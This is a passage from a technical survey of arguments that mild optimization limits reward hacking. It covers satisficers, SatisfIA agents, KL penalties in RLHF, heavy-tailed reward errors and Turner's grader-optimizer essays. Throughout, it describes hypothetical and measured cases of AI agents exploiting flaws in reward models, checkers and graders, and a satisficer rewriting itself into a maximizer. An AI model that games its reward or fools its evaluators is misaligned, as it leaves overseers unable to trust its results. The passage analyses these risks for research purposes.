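so the selection multiplies the weight on each v by e^(tv/4), apart from factors that matter less and less. As t grows, this pushes the plans towards the top of the band, where V = 1. The approach is slow and not even steady: the average true value is about 0.32 at a threshold of 4, 0.57 at 10 and 0.89 at 40.

The footnote's main point still holds despite the slip, because true value stays bounded either way, whereas under independence it would grow without limit. A limit of 0 would be correct if the noisy band ran from −1 to 0. If it ran from −2 to −1, the limit would be −1, and a demanding satisficer would do worse than someone choosing plans at random. A designer who confirmed that the errors were unbiased and light-tailed would still miss this problem.

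### Satisficers that become maximizers

So far the satisficer has chosen from a list of plans. Armstrong considers one that can also modify itself. It values paperclips and has a target of 9, so it is content once it is 90% sure that it has built ten. The argument runs:

1. A maximizer gets at least as many paperclips on average as a satisficer with the same options.
2. So if the satisficer has any strategy that meets its target, it can also meet the target by turning itself into a maximizer.
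3. For a self-improving agent, this may be simpler than carrying out a complicated strategy itself.
4. Therefore, unless its designers are very good at forbidding this, a satisficer is as likely to be dangerous as a maximizer.

The second premise shows only that becoming a maximizer is acceptable to the satisficer, not that it is likely. The conclusion requires this option to come up early or often among the acceptable ones, and the only support for that is the appeal to simplicity. Commenters challenged this step, and one asked why a satisficer whose expected result was already high enough would bother to change. Armstrong answered that becoming a maximizer would meet the requirement by itself, whereas remaining a satisficer might not.

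A reader called BruceyB then supplied a case in which a satisficer can meet its target only by becoming a maximizer. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she can take 9 or turn them down and get 10. As a satisficer she would take the 9, so her average before the toss is 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximizer she would choose the 10 and average 9, so she rewrites herself as a maximizer before the toss.

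The example works because 9 is also the highest average any strategy can achieve in this game. With a target of 8.5, Sally could stay as she is. Another commenter noted that she could avoid the rewrite by choosing a whole strategy in advance, including the decision to refuse the 9. Armstrong concluded that an agent that chooses this way would often behave like a maximizer already. But a further reply observed that when several strategies meet the target, the agent can still break ties in its original way, so it remains closer to a satisficer.

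Some of the disagreement was over definitions. If the agent only needs an expected value of 9 paperclips, it will accept a gamble with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the gamble's expected value is 10. One commenter found it more natural to count no paperclips beyond the ninth, which makes the gamble nearly worthless, so the agent makes nine. Armstrong replied to a similar suggestion that such an agent is just a maximizer with a bounded utility function.

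### Choosing among acceptable plans

Armstrong later put more weight on a different objection, that the target does not determine which plan a satisficer will choose ("Satisficers' undefined behaviour", a March 2015 post listed on GreaterWrong's *Satisficer* page). An agent that needs one paperclip can press a button that makes one. It can also turn itself into a maximizer that will press the button, or seize a factory before pressing it. All of these plans meet the target. If the designers want the least disruptive one, they have to build that preference in separately.

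The SatisfIA project, in *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs*, rejects ordinary satisficing because an agent told to achieve *at least* some amount would "still be happy to maximize". Its agents instead aim for an expected total *equal* to a target. The project proves that an agent with a correct model of the world can achieve any expected total between the lowest and highest available.

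One way to achieve an exact expected score is to choose at random between the policies with the highest and lowest totals. The project itself explains why that would be a disaster. Suppose an agent has to restore an average global temperature of 14°C, and its extreme options are an ice age at 4°C and a runaway greenhouse effect at 34°C. If it causes the ice age with a probability of two-thirds and the greenhouse effect with a probability of one-third, the expected temperature is exactly 14°C. An agent that aims for an exact score instead of a minimum one therefore still has to choose well among acceptable plans.

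SatisfIA's proposed agents therefore select intermediate actions and apply further criteria, such as limiting how much they change their surroundings. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) extends the approach to several measures, with a set of acceptable values in place of a single target. Many policies will usually qualify, which the project treats as an opportunity to choose safe ones. Safety then depends on the extra criteria, and a policy that satisfies them while exploiting the original measure would still be using a loophole.

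The project also assumes that designers write the decision algorithm by hand rather than letting it emerge from training. This excludes systems made of a single large neural network, so the guarantees do not apply to today's language models.

### Rewards with a ceiling

Another way to discourage extremes is to limit what an agent can gain from them, but this does not give it a reason to stop. *Superintelligence 12*, part of a reading guide to Nick Bostrom's book on advanced AI, summarizes the problem using an agent that aims only to make ten paperclips. After the tenth, the agent can still devote resources to checking that it has made ten, because it can never be certain. An agent that maximizes a bounded score may go to great lengths to become slightly more likely to achieve it.

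In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested a bounded reward in small simulated worlds. In the main task, an agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agent received a reward for finishing and an internal reward for relieving three artificial needs, somewhat like hunger. Because the internal reward equalled the reduction in need, it could not total more than 0.75 in an episode. Some agents also had an action that reset all their needs to zero without helping with the task.

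Agents learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs without the reset action and in 2 of 80 with it. In a second task, they succeeded in 20 of 20 runs without it and 0 of 20 with it.

Using the reset did not yield more reward than doing the task. On every layout Metoyer checked, an agent could finish the task while using the reset once or twice and get a total reward of at least 1.46. The trained agents got about 0.7. Their behaviour stayed close to random, and in some settings they used the reset less often than chance. Metoyer therefore describes the result as a failure to learn the task, which is a more cautious claim than that the agents learned to tamper. A penalty of 0.1 per reset restored success in all 20 runs, while a penalty of 0.01 restored it in only 3.

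The learning algorithm was designed to maximize reward and had no rule for stopping, so the experiment does not test satisficing directly. It is evidence against the claim that agents will not game a reward when they can gain little by doing so. The ceiling worked as intended and the honest plan scored highest, but the agents still did not find that plan.

### Assumptions in the satisficing argument

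| Assumption | Status |
|---|---|
| Tails | The basic argument supposes that loopholes have extreme scores, which need not be true. For very high thresholds, *Catastrophic Goodhart* states exact tail conditions. |
| Independence | Stated in Theorems 5 and 6, and acknowledged in the same paper as doubtful in practice. Without it, even unbiased errors with light tails can make a high threshold harmful. |
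| Prior coverage of loopholes | Needed, and not supplied by the threshold. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* argues for it with a sample of ordinary responses. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* relies on added safety criteria instead. |
| Prior coverage of good plans | Needed, because the system has to come across an honest plan that clears the bar before it comes across a loophole. A high bar on a hard task makes this less likely. |

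## The pretrained model as a regularizer: penalties for moving away from it

Quantilizers and random satisficers are only as safe as the distribution they draw from. Pretraining gives language models such a distribution by teaching them to continue text that people wrote. Developers then train the model further to raise a proxy score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a reward model, which has learned from people's comparisons to predict which of two responses they would prefer. RLHF typically includes a penalty for moving away from the earlier model, often a version already fine-tuned on example answers. The usual reason for the penalty, given in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that a model trained on the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors.

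The hope is that people seldom exploit loopholes in what they write, so the pretrained model seldom does either, and a model that stays close to it will seldom do so. The best theoretical account of the penalty is *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022), which shows that training with the penalty amounts to Bayesian updating, with the pretrained model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

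The paper's conclusion is narrower than a claim that the penalty prevents loophole-seeking. It uses the result to explain why penalized models stay fluent and varied, whereas plain reward maximization would put all the probability on the single highest-scoring text. It treats this collapse as a separate problem from a faulty reward, since nobody would want a model that writes only one text, however good. Its limitations section acknowledges that language models can exploit errors in a reward model. An argument that AI systems will not seek loopholes can use the paper's mathematics, but it needs further premises.

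### The optimum under a KL penalty

Write P(x) for the base probability of a response x, and Q(x) for its probability after training. The KL divergence of Q from P is the average of log(Q(x)/P(x)) over the trained model's responses. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. Training maximizes

average U under Q − β × KL(Q‖P),

where β is the amount of score that each nat costs. Now consider the distribution

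Q\*(x) = P(x) × e^(U(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is the average of e^(U/β) under P, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

U(x) = β log(Q\*(x)/P(x)) + β log Z.

Putting this into the objective cancels P and leaves

β log Z − β × KL(Q‖Q\*).

The first term does not depend on Q. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when Q equals Q\*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes the same proof.

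1. The pretrained model gives loopholes very little probability.
2. Further training maximizes the average score minus β times the KL divergence from that model.
3. The best distribution under this objective multiplies each base probability by e^(U/β), then rescales.
4. No loophole outscores ordinary responses by many times β.
5. Therefore the trained model will seldom use a loophole.

Korbak and colleagues supply the third premise. The first is a prior coverage assumption and the fourth is a tail assumption.

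### A one-in-a-million loophole

Suppose the pretrained model gives a loophole a probability of one in a million, and every other response gets the same score, which is lower than the loophole's. The penalty then has the following effect.

| Loophole's score advantage | Its odds rise by a factor of | Its probability after training |
|---|---|---|
| 7β | 1,097 | 0.11% |
| 10β | 22,026 | 2.2% |
| 14β | 1.2 million | 55% |
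| 20β | 485 million | 99.8% |

The loophole goes from negligible to dominant over a fairly small range of scores, because its odds grow exponentially with its score advantage. Making the loophole ten times rarer raises the advantage it needs to dominate by only 2.3β.

A quantilizer gives much firmer protection. With q = 1%, it could raise this loophole's probability to at most one in 10,000. Its KL divergence from the base distribution would be ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. A model constrained only to stay within the same KL divergence could raise the loophole's probability to 38%. KL divergence is an average over responses, so one response can account for most of the permitted divergence, whereas a quantilizer's cap applies to every response separately.

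### Heavy-tailed errors

If the proxy score has a heavy tail, the fourth premise fails for every β. The average of e^(U/β) is then infinite, so Z does not exist and the objective has no maximum. *Catastrophic Goodhart* derives the consequences in its first three theorems, none of which assumes independence.

Theorem 1 shows that for any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, another distribution can have an arbitrarily high mean while its KL divergence from the first is arbitrarily small. The proof raises the total probability of values above a high threshold t to c/t, for a chosen constant c. Since those values all exceed t, they contribute at least c to the mean. The KL divergence is roughly c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which their probability increased. In a heavy tail that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence approaches zero as t rises.

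The t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, from the earlier best-of-n example, shows how cheap this is when c = 10.

| Threshold t | Share of responses above t | Average error | KL cost in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 15 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 15 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 |

If the error were normal with a standard deviation of 1, raising its average to 15 would cost at least 112.5 nats.

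By Theorem 2, a limit on KL divergence does limit the mean when tails are light, and this applies to the true value V. If V is normal with a standard deviation of 1, a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats can shift its average by at most 0.024. So in the last row of the table, the model's average score has risen by about 15 while its average true value has hardly moved.

Theorem 3 extends the result from distributions of scores to language models. In text generation, adding a token to a text has only one possible outcome, and the reward depends only on the finished text. We can therefore reweight whole texts according to their rewards and then work out the next-token probabilities that produce the reweighted distribution. Texts with equal rewards keep their relative odds, so the reweighting produces no more KL divergence than Theorem 1 requires. Theorem 3 does not cover agents whose actions have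 unpredictable effects.

The theorems imply that if the score is heavy-tailed and true value V is light-tailed, a model can achieve an arbitrarily high average score with a vanishing penalty while being no better than the model it started from. The paper calls this catastrophic Goodhart, although the model here only fails to improve. A real catastrophe would require V to have a heavy lower tail, as when one action in a billion does enormous damage. Theorem 1 would then apply to the damage too, and a model could do any amount of it with negligible KL divergence.

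The theorems show that such models exist, but not that training would find them. According to the paper, the score and the KL divergence would more likely both grow without limit, in which case true value might grow as well. A reader of an early online version pointed out that training has to encounter the extreme responses before it can reinforce them, and that such huge rewards would be easy to spot as outliers. The author agreed and changed a claim that detection could be "impossible" to "difficult". The remaining worry was that future systems might work out how to get an extreme reward without having received one.

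### Light-tailed, independent errors

Theorem 4 covers the favourable case. If V and X both have light tails, V has no upper limit and U has a continuous distribution, then the average true value of the optimal model grows without limit as β approaches zero. The formal statement omits independence, but according to the paper's discussion section, the theorem requires it.

This follows from the formula for Q\*, where the weight e^(U/β) equals e^(V/β) times e^(X/β) because U = V + X. If V and X are independent, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of V, so training reweights true value exactly as it would if the score had no error. For example, if V is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its mean after training is 1/β.

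If X and V are dependent, the result can reverse. If X = −2V, for example, then U = −V, and training drives true value down without limit even though both tails are still light. The tails also have to be lighter than exponential for the limit to make sense. With an exponential error of mean 1, Z is already infinite at β = 1, so no optimal model exists at that β or any smaller one.

### How heavy the tails of real reward models are

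Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso also measured the scores of two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with these models, and used Starling to score 16,000 shorter sequences that the chat model Llama 2 generated. The smaller model's scores on random text looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores on the generated text. An outlier made Starling's scores on random text ambiguous, though one standard estimate of tail thickness was consistent with a light tail.

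Samples of this size reveal little about the far tail, so the researchers also ran an adversarial search, which kept altering token sequences to raise Starling's score. The best sequence scored about 2.24, but Llama 2 would produce it with a probability of only around one in 10⁵⁸². They considered a model that gives this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like Llama 2. It would be 13.35 nats from Llama 2 and would gain about 0.026 in average score. (The printed formulas seem to have sign slips, since these results follow only if the sequence's log-probability was −1,339.7 and Llama 2's average score was about −0.33.)

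Selecting roughly the best one in 630,000 of Llama 2's own responses would use the same 13.35 nats and, according to the paper, would raise the score far more. For loopholes of this kind, the penalty works as intended. The search provides less evidence about fluent loopholes, such as a confident wrong answer, which the base model may produce once in a thousand responses. The researchers also acknowledge that a stronger search might find higher rewards.

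Even so, *Catastrophic Goodhart* concludes that the KL penalty cannot by itself explain why RLHF currently works. If the errors were light-tailed and independent of true value, Theorem 4 would rule out overoptimization, in which further training on the proxy reduces true value, but earlier experiments had observed overoptimization. The paper's preferred explanation is that error and true value are dependent. It also raises the possibilities that the earlier reward models had heavier tails than the two it measured, or that a better search would find heavy tails in open models too.

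### The overoptimization curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) reported those experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Paying people to judge enough responses would have been expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgment. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the gold model's labels, then optimized language models against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

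The gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, and a and b as constants for each reward model, the curves fitted these formulas:

- best-of-n: d(a − b d)
- reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d)

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/2b and returns to its starting level at d = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. The researchers chose this formula using data for n up to 1,000, and it predicted the results for n up to 60,000, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 10 nats. Larger proxy models and more training comparisons gave better gold scores.

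This partly supports the argument for staying close to the base model, since the gold score fell only after the model had moved beyond a certain distance. But when Gao and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty, the gold score appeared to depend only on how far the model had moved, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. At any given distance, penalized models had higher proxy scores but not higher gold scores. The researchers warn that this finding may depend on their training settings. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which uses the Bayesian result in a discussion of AI safety, likewise notes that explicit KL penalties often change little compared with early stopping.

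Gao and colleagues also recognized that the falling curves implied either a different kind of error distribution or some dependence between error and true value. If true value is normally distributed, and the error is independent of it and either normal or confined to a very narrow range, a higher proxy score always means a higher expected gold score.

### Whether anything follows without independence

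In an exchange about the online version of the heavy-tail argument, a reader asked what happens to true value when both it and the error have heavy tails. A co-author answered that it could be anything, because KL divergence puts essentially no restriction on the average of a heavy-tailed quantity. True value could be infinite and error infinitely negative, or the reverse. A prediction requires assumptions about how value and error are jointly distributed and how selection works. If they are independent and the threshold rises, whichever has the heavier tail usually dominates, much as in Theorem 5. But the co-author called independence "pretty unrealistic" and saw no obvious way to weaken the assumption.

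The reader concluded that "we can predict effectively nothing without independence", and that theory could therefore justify almost any real outcome. The author still expected errors to have the heavier tail, because reward hacking in reinforcement learning often reaches very high scores and because most metrics work only while people keep watching and correcting them. The outcome would then depend on how good the most overestimated results were, and the author saw no reason to expect them to be very good. A continually updated reward model as capable as the system it scores might be an exception.

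Knowing the tails of true value V and error X separately, plus the KL divergence, is not enough to tell whether true value goes up or down. The later version of *Catastrophic Goodhart* states that the joint distribution of V and X determines the limit. Some predictions can be made without knowing that joint distribution. Taylor's bound for quantilizers holds under any dependence between V and X. The overoptimization curves, which did not assume independent errors, also predicted results well beyond the data used to fit them. A developer who can measure true value at modest levels of optimization may therefore be able to extrapolate to higher levels without any theory of the errors.

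### Penalizing a different kind of distance

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) give a guarantee based on correlation in *Correlated Proxies*. They call a reward a proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the situations and actions that a base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a system optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In their traffic simulation, where a few autonomous cars drive among human drivers, the proxy is average speed and the true aim is short journeys. Optimizing for speed makes the autonomous cars block the motorway's on-ramp, which lets traffic already on the motorway flow freely.

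Their theorem replaces KL divergence with chi-squared divergence (χ²), which is the average of Q/P − 1 over the trained system's behaviour. Measuring each reward's improvement over the base policy in standard deviations, it guarantees that

true improvement ≥ (1/r) × (proxy improvement − √((1 − r²) χ²)).

χ² divergence increases much more than KL divergence when a policy makes rare behaviour more common. Raising the probability of a loophole from one in a million to 1% gives a KL divergence of 0.08 nats but a χ² of 100. In the last row of the heavy-tail table, where the KL divergence was 0.0003 nats, χ² is about 91 million. With a χ² of 100 and a correlation of 0.9 between the proxy and true rewards, the proxy would have to improve by more than 4.4 standard deviations before the theorem guaranteed any true improvement. The theorem requires both rewards to have finite variance under the base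 policy, but it doesn't require independence or light tails.

For the second change, Laidlaw and colleagues have the penalty compare two systems' occupancy measures, meaning how often each system ends up in each situation and takes each action there. An ordinary KL penalty compares the choices the systems would make in the same situation. In a simulation of insulin treatment, a controller that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy's choices, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that writes a single response, the two comparisons are equivalent.

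They tested the penalties in five settings. The table gives the median true reward over five runs at whichever penalty strength worked best. Higher values are better.

| Setting | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on choices | χ² penalty on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin treatment (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
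| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato-watering robot | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

The KL penalty prevented nearly all of the damage in every setting, which is good evidence for the basic argument. But in the pandemic and insulin simulations, it did so by keeping the system about as good as the base policy. χ² had only a small advantage over KL in RLHF (16.94 against 16.81), and the KL runs varied by about 0.27. Choosing the best penalty strength also requires knowing the true reward, which a developer normally does not know. The comparison has no unpenalized run that stopped early, so it does not contradict Gao and colleagues.

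In the RLHF row, training without a penalty reduced the true reward from 16.37 to 9.16. Selection could not have caused this drop if the errors were independent of the true reward. The errors must therefore have been larger on worse responses, unless the training process itself degraded the model.

### When the base model is an imitator

The first premise is that the pretrained model gives loopholes very little probability, and the reason offered is that people seldom produce them. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) challenge this step in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. A model that imitates people has to leave some probability for things they would never do, because its data cannot rule all of them out. If a person would never take some action and the imitator gives it one chance in a million, the penalty for a system that takes it is 13.8 nats relative to the imitator but infinite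 relative to the person.

Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and favours those with short programs. It works roughly like this:

1. Take any hypothesis about human behaviour that fits the data.
2. Build a second hypothesis that agrees with it until some particular event occurs, and predicts reward-maximizing behaviour from then on.
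3. If the event has never occurred, the data fit both hypotheses equally well.
4. The second program is longer only by what it takes to describe the event, the reward and the search for a good plan, so the imitator must take it fairly seriously.

If the extra description takes 20 bits, the imitator assigns reward maximization after the event a probability of at least about one in a million. A system can then switch to maximizing reward for a one-time penalty of at most 13.9 nats, no matter how long it acts afterward. More data helps very slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

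Cohen and colleagues tested part of this idea on Mixtral, an open language model. They trained an agent to write a teacher's lines in a conversation while Mixtral wrote the student's. The agent received more reward when the student's replies were more positive, and an empty reply counted as neutral, scoring 0.5 out of 1. Over a conversation of 256 tokens, the agent could move at most 10 or 20 nats from Mixtral's behaviour.

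With an allowance of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The first few silences used much of the allowance, but Mixtral then assigned a high probability to more silence, so staying silent used almost none. With 10 nats, the agent did this only part of the time. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, rated the untrained model's teaching above the 20-nat agent's in 89% of comparisons and above the 10-nat agent's in 85%. The 20-nat agent was silent more often in longer conversations, even though the same total allowance left less for each token. This is a good reason to judge a penalty by its total over the conversation rather than its average per token.

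The experiment shows that, within a small KL allowance, a model can switch lastingly to behaviour that the training data probably hardly ever contained. It does not confirm the whole theory. Silence was simple, but not because it maximized reward, and Mixtral is far from an ideal Bayesian reasoner.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis would give it. With high probability, a system that stays within a KL limit of this imitator also stays within the same limit of the real person. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the system asks for help with the remaining probability. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version. The proposal would also hold back systems meant to far outperform people.

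### Reasoning models and the disappearing penalty

Many developers of reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, have stopped using the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system, calls it unnecessary for such models because they can diverge far from their starting point during training. Because of reward hacking, DAPO also replaces a learned reward model with a rule that gives 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for anything else. In *Lecture 10* of a course on training language models, Nathan Lambert reports that GLM-5 removed the penalty in 2026 to speed up improvement, and that the Kimi recipes from K2 to K3 have no KL penalty. Lambert also lists Open-Reasoner-Zero, Magistral and Skywork OR-1 among the 2025 systems trained without one.

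Where researchers keep the penalty, it is often weak. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives 0.04 as a typical β for training with automatically checkable rewards, and treats β = 1 as a severe stress test. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) used 0.005, which only moderately reduced collapse in a small model. In the mathematical training runs of *PrAg-PO* (2026), a β of 0.04 delayed the collapse of training but clearly lowered accuracy. Lambert's team found the same trade-off while training an agent to use a computer terminal, and set β to zero. An exception is *Ring-Zero* (2026), a project that trained a trillion-parameter reasoning model. In its tests on a smaller model, the reward crashed without the penalty, so the reason for keeping it was to stabilize training rather than to prevent the model from exploiting loopholes.

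At β = 0.04, the penalty itself offers little protection against loopholes, and protection comes almost entirely from the base model's ability to do the task. Suppose a response earns 1 if it passes an automatic check and 0 if it fails, and the penalty applies to whole responses. The optimal model's odds of passing are then about 72 billion times the base model's. If the base model can't solve the problem honestly but finds a loophole that passes once in a million attempts, the optimal model uses the loophole more than 99.99% of the time. If the base model also solves the problem honestly in 10% of attempts, those solutions get the same boost, and the optimal model uses the loophole in only about one response in 100,000.

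Without a penalty, the second premise is false, and the argument in its original form does not apply. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that with β = 0 the objective no longer refers to the base model. The base model can still influence the result through the training process. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds, in a theoretical model of this training, that a system without a KL term collapses onto the valid strategies that were most probable at the start. A loophole counts as valid if the checker accepts it. Lambert cites further evidence that reinforcement learning on a model's own samples tends to find solutions close to the original model, even without a penalty.

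This suggests a replacement argument, that training won't reinforce rare loopholes because they never appear in its samples. As with best-of-n, this depends on the number of draws. Over a billion sampled responses, a one-in-a-million loophole would appear about a thousand times, and training would reinforce it each time. The argument also assumes that loopholes stay rare as the model changes and gains abilities. Newer methods limit how far a model can drift from the recent version that generated its training samples, but it can still move far from where it started over many updates.

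Another reason for dropping the penalty, according to Lambert, is that checkable rewards are much less prone to overoptimization than reward models. This argument relies on the checker, rather than the pretrained model, to prevent exploitation. A correct checker leaves few errors to exploit, but AlphaEvolve got round Tao's polygon checker, which was also an automatic test.

### Assumptions in the KL-penalty argument

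| Assumption | Status |
|---|---|
| Tails | Needed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* states the condition and argues from two reward models that current scores probably meet it. It expects that future rewards may not. |
| Independence | Needed for Theorem 4, and stated in the paper's discussion, which doubts that it holds in practice. Laidlaw and colleagues use a correlation under the base policy instead. |
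| Prior coverage of loopholes | Needed. Korbak and colleagues do not argue for it, because their conclusion concerns fluency and variety. Cohen and colleagues argue that an imitator may give too much probability to behaviour that people would never show. |
| Prior coverage of good plans | Needed whenever β is small compared with the reward for success. If the base model rarely succeeds honestly, even a very rare loophole can take over. |

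## Turner's argument that agents with values are not argmax maximizers

Quantilizers, satisficers and KL penalties limit how far a system goes in pursuing a score. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in three essays from 2022 that designers are mistaken to make a high score the agent's goal in the first place. In his view, an agent that valued the right things directly would have no reason to look for plans that fool the agent itself.

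Turner's claim concerns one source of loopholes, which is an agent's own search for errors in whatever grades its plans. It does not imply that agents with values are safe. Such an agent can still misjudge a plan, fall for an adversary's deception, or value the wrong things. Turner writes that a superintelligent agent that cared about paperclips and not about people would kill everyone.

### The two children

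In Turner's thought experiment, a mother wants her son to take school seriously and can choose what he cares about. He could be an "evaluation-child", who wants to do whatever his mother would evaluate as working hard and behaving well, or a "value-child", who wants to work hard and behave well.

At first the two children act alike. Evaluation-child chooses plans by how highly his mental model of his mother rates them. In time he notices that it gives slightly higher ratings to plans involving the gym teacher, whom she has a crush on, so he works a little less and spends more time near the gym. Later he discovers that if he writes a certain string of symbols on a blackboard and tilts his head at 63 degrees, the model gives a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. Value-child has no reason to use this trick, however clever he becomes, because it involves no hard work.

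Turner uses "grader-optimizer" for agents like evaluation-child and "values-executor" for agents like value-child. A clarification from December 2022 defines a grader-optimizer as an agent whose main or only aim is a high output from the grader. A person would be a grader-optimizer if their only goal in life were to find the plan they would rate as most fun. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend a day with a brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is using a grader but is not a grader-optimizer.

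The middle essay, *Don’t align agents to evaluations of plans* (2022), adds that the grader need not physically exist. An agent could judge plans by how highly Albert Einstein would rate them after some thought. The essay also distinguishes a grader that an agent aims to please from the rewards the agent receives in training. Those rewards shape what the agent comes to want, but it need not come to want the rewards themselves.

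*Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* compares two people who are obsessed with diamonds, one preferring pink and the other white, with an AI that wants high evaluations of its diamond-making. Turner expects that both people would make diamonds if they became superintelligent, but that the AI would not. On this view, wanting good evaluations is a different goal from wanting diamonds, rather than a slightly inaccurate version of it.

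The argument can be rebuilt like this:

1. An agent that aims at a high output from a grader benefits from any plan that fools the grader.
2. Every grader that people could build for a wide range of plans can be fooled, and a capable agent will find out how.
3. An agent with values chooses its plans, including plans about what to think about next, by their predicted effect on the things it values.
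4. Such an agent can predict that searching for plans that fool its own judgment would lead to less of what it values.
5. The plans it considers otherwise are only slightly overestimated.
6. Therefore it will not seek out plans that fool it, and it avoids the worst of the optimizer's curse.

The fifth premise is a claim about both tails and prior coverage. Without it, the agent still would not want to fool itself, but it could accidentally find a plan whose value it badly overestimates.

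### Why Turner gives up on graders

An agent that picks the highest-graded of all possible plans has to grade every one, including those that are best at fooling the grader. Turner imagines a grader made up of enhanced humans who spend 5,000 years thinking about how many diamonds a plan would produce. Among so many possible plans, some sequence of actions would impair their judgment and make them write down a huge number. A formula that counts the diamonds in existence 100 years from now could be exploited more simply, because it may be easier to make a lot of diamonds exist briefly on that date than to make diamonds that last.

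In *Don’t align agents to evaluations of plans*, Turner is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an agent of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter.

Turner accepts that some maximizers would not exploit their graders. One reader pointed out that a grader could give 1 to sitting on a chair and chewing gum in one exact way, and 0 to everything else, and that a maximizer would then do exactly that. Turner agreed, and restated the problem as getting a maximizer to choose a plan that its designers wanted but could not have specified themselves. Turner also expects little trouble when the agent has only a few possible actions. But if the actions include writing three paragraphs of English, Turner expects a smart agent to find some that exploit the grader.

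Turner's questions about quantilizers and satisficers also came up in earlier sections. Turner asks which base distribution and threshold a quantilizer should use, and whether any threshold on a uniform distribution over plans would select mostly plans that produce real diamonds. For a satisficer with a grader whose top score is 1, Turner asks how many bad plans also score 1, and suspects that there are many.

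The fewer specific actions a strategy requires, the more plans carry it out. Suppose a plan has 1,000 steps, with ten possible actions at each. Persuading the grader directly to give a top score takes 100 specific actions, while launching a program that persuades the grader takes 70. If the remaining steps make no difference, plans that launch the program outnumber the others by 10³⁰ to one. A uniform choice among top-scoring plans would then nearly always launch the program, which in Turner's version is a hostile superintelligence.

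This is a prior coverage argument, and it invites the same question about Turner's alternative. A values-executor also draws its plans from somewhere.

### How values steer a search

In shard theory, which Turner developed with Quintin Pope, a value is a collection of learned influences on decisions, called shards. A person who values candy might have thousands of small rules. One leads the person to plan how to get candy when they are hungry and can get some. Another makes the person salivate at the word "candy". Deleting the salivation rule would not stop the person from valuing candy, and two people with somewhat different rules can both value it.

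Turner summarizes this as "Values steer optimization; they are not optimized against." Nothing inside the person searches for the input that activates the candy rules most strongly. Turner accepts that if something did, it would probably find a situation that activated the rules without providing any candy. So a value that is harmless when it influences decisions can be dangerous when something tries to maximize it.

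*Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* illustrates this with value-child's first day at school. His friends start talking about the video game Fortnite. He predicts that if he stays, he will still be thinking about games during his maths class and will learn less. Because he now values working hard, this prediction prompts him to look for the cause of the problem and then for a way to remove it. He asks a friend about a homework problem and starts walking away. He comes up with this plan because he cares about working, without ever trying to produce a plan that he would rate highly as hard work.

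The example also shows why reflection matters to the argument, since value-child chooses what to think about later using the same values that guide everything else he does. Turner applies this to an AI that values diamonds. Suppose a plan contains a simulated superintelligence that would fool the AI into giving the plan the highest possible rating if the AI examined it in detail. The AI first has to decide whether to examine the plan, and it can predict that doing so would not lead to many diamonds. In Turner's illustration, the AI would give the plan itself the largest number the computer can store, but it gives the idea of evaluating the plan −1.

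Vivek Hebbar, a commenter, gave a more formal version, in which an agent has an internal evaluator meant to approximate some ideal measure. If the agent considers searching widely and carrying out whatever the evaluator rates highest, the evaluator can predict that the search would turn up the evaluator's mistakes, so it gives the proposal a low rating. Turner liked the result but rejected the ideal measure, because on the shard account people have nothing beyond their many learned influences for an evaluator to approximate.

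Either version requires the agent to recognize a dangerous line of thought before following it. This is easy when a plan's description mentions a manipulative superintelligence. It is harder when a plan looks ordinary but goes wrong because the agent's picture of the world is wrong, since the agent uses that same picture to decide whether the plan is worth thinking about.

### How large the errors are

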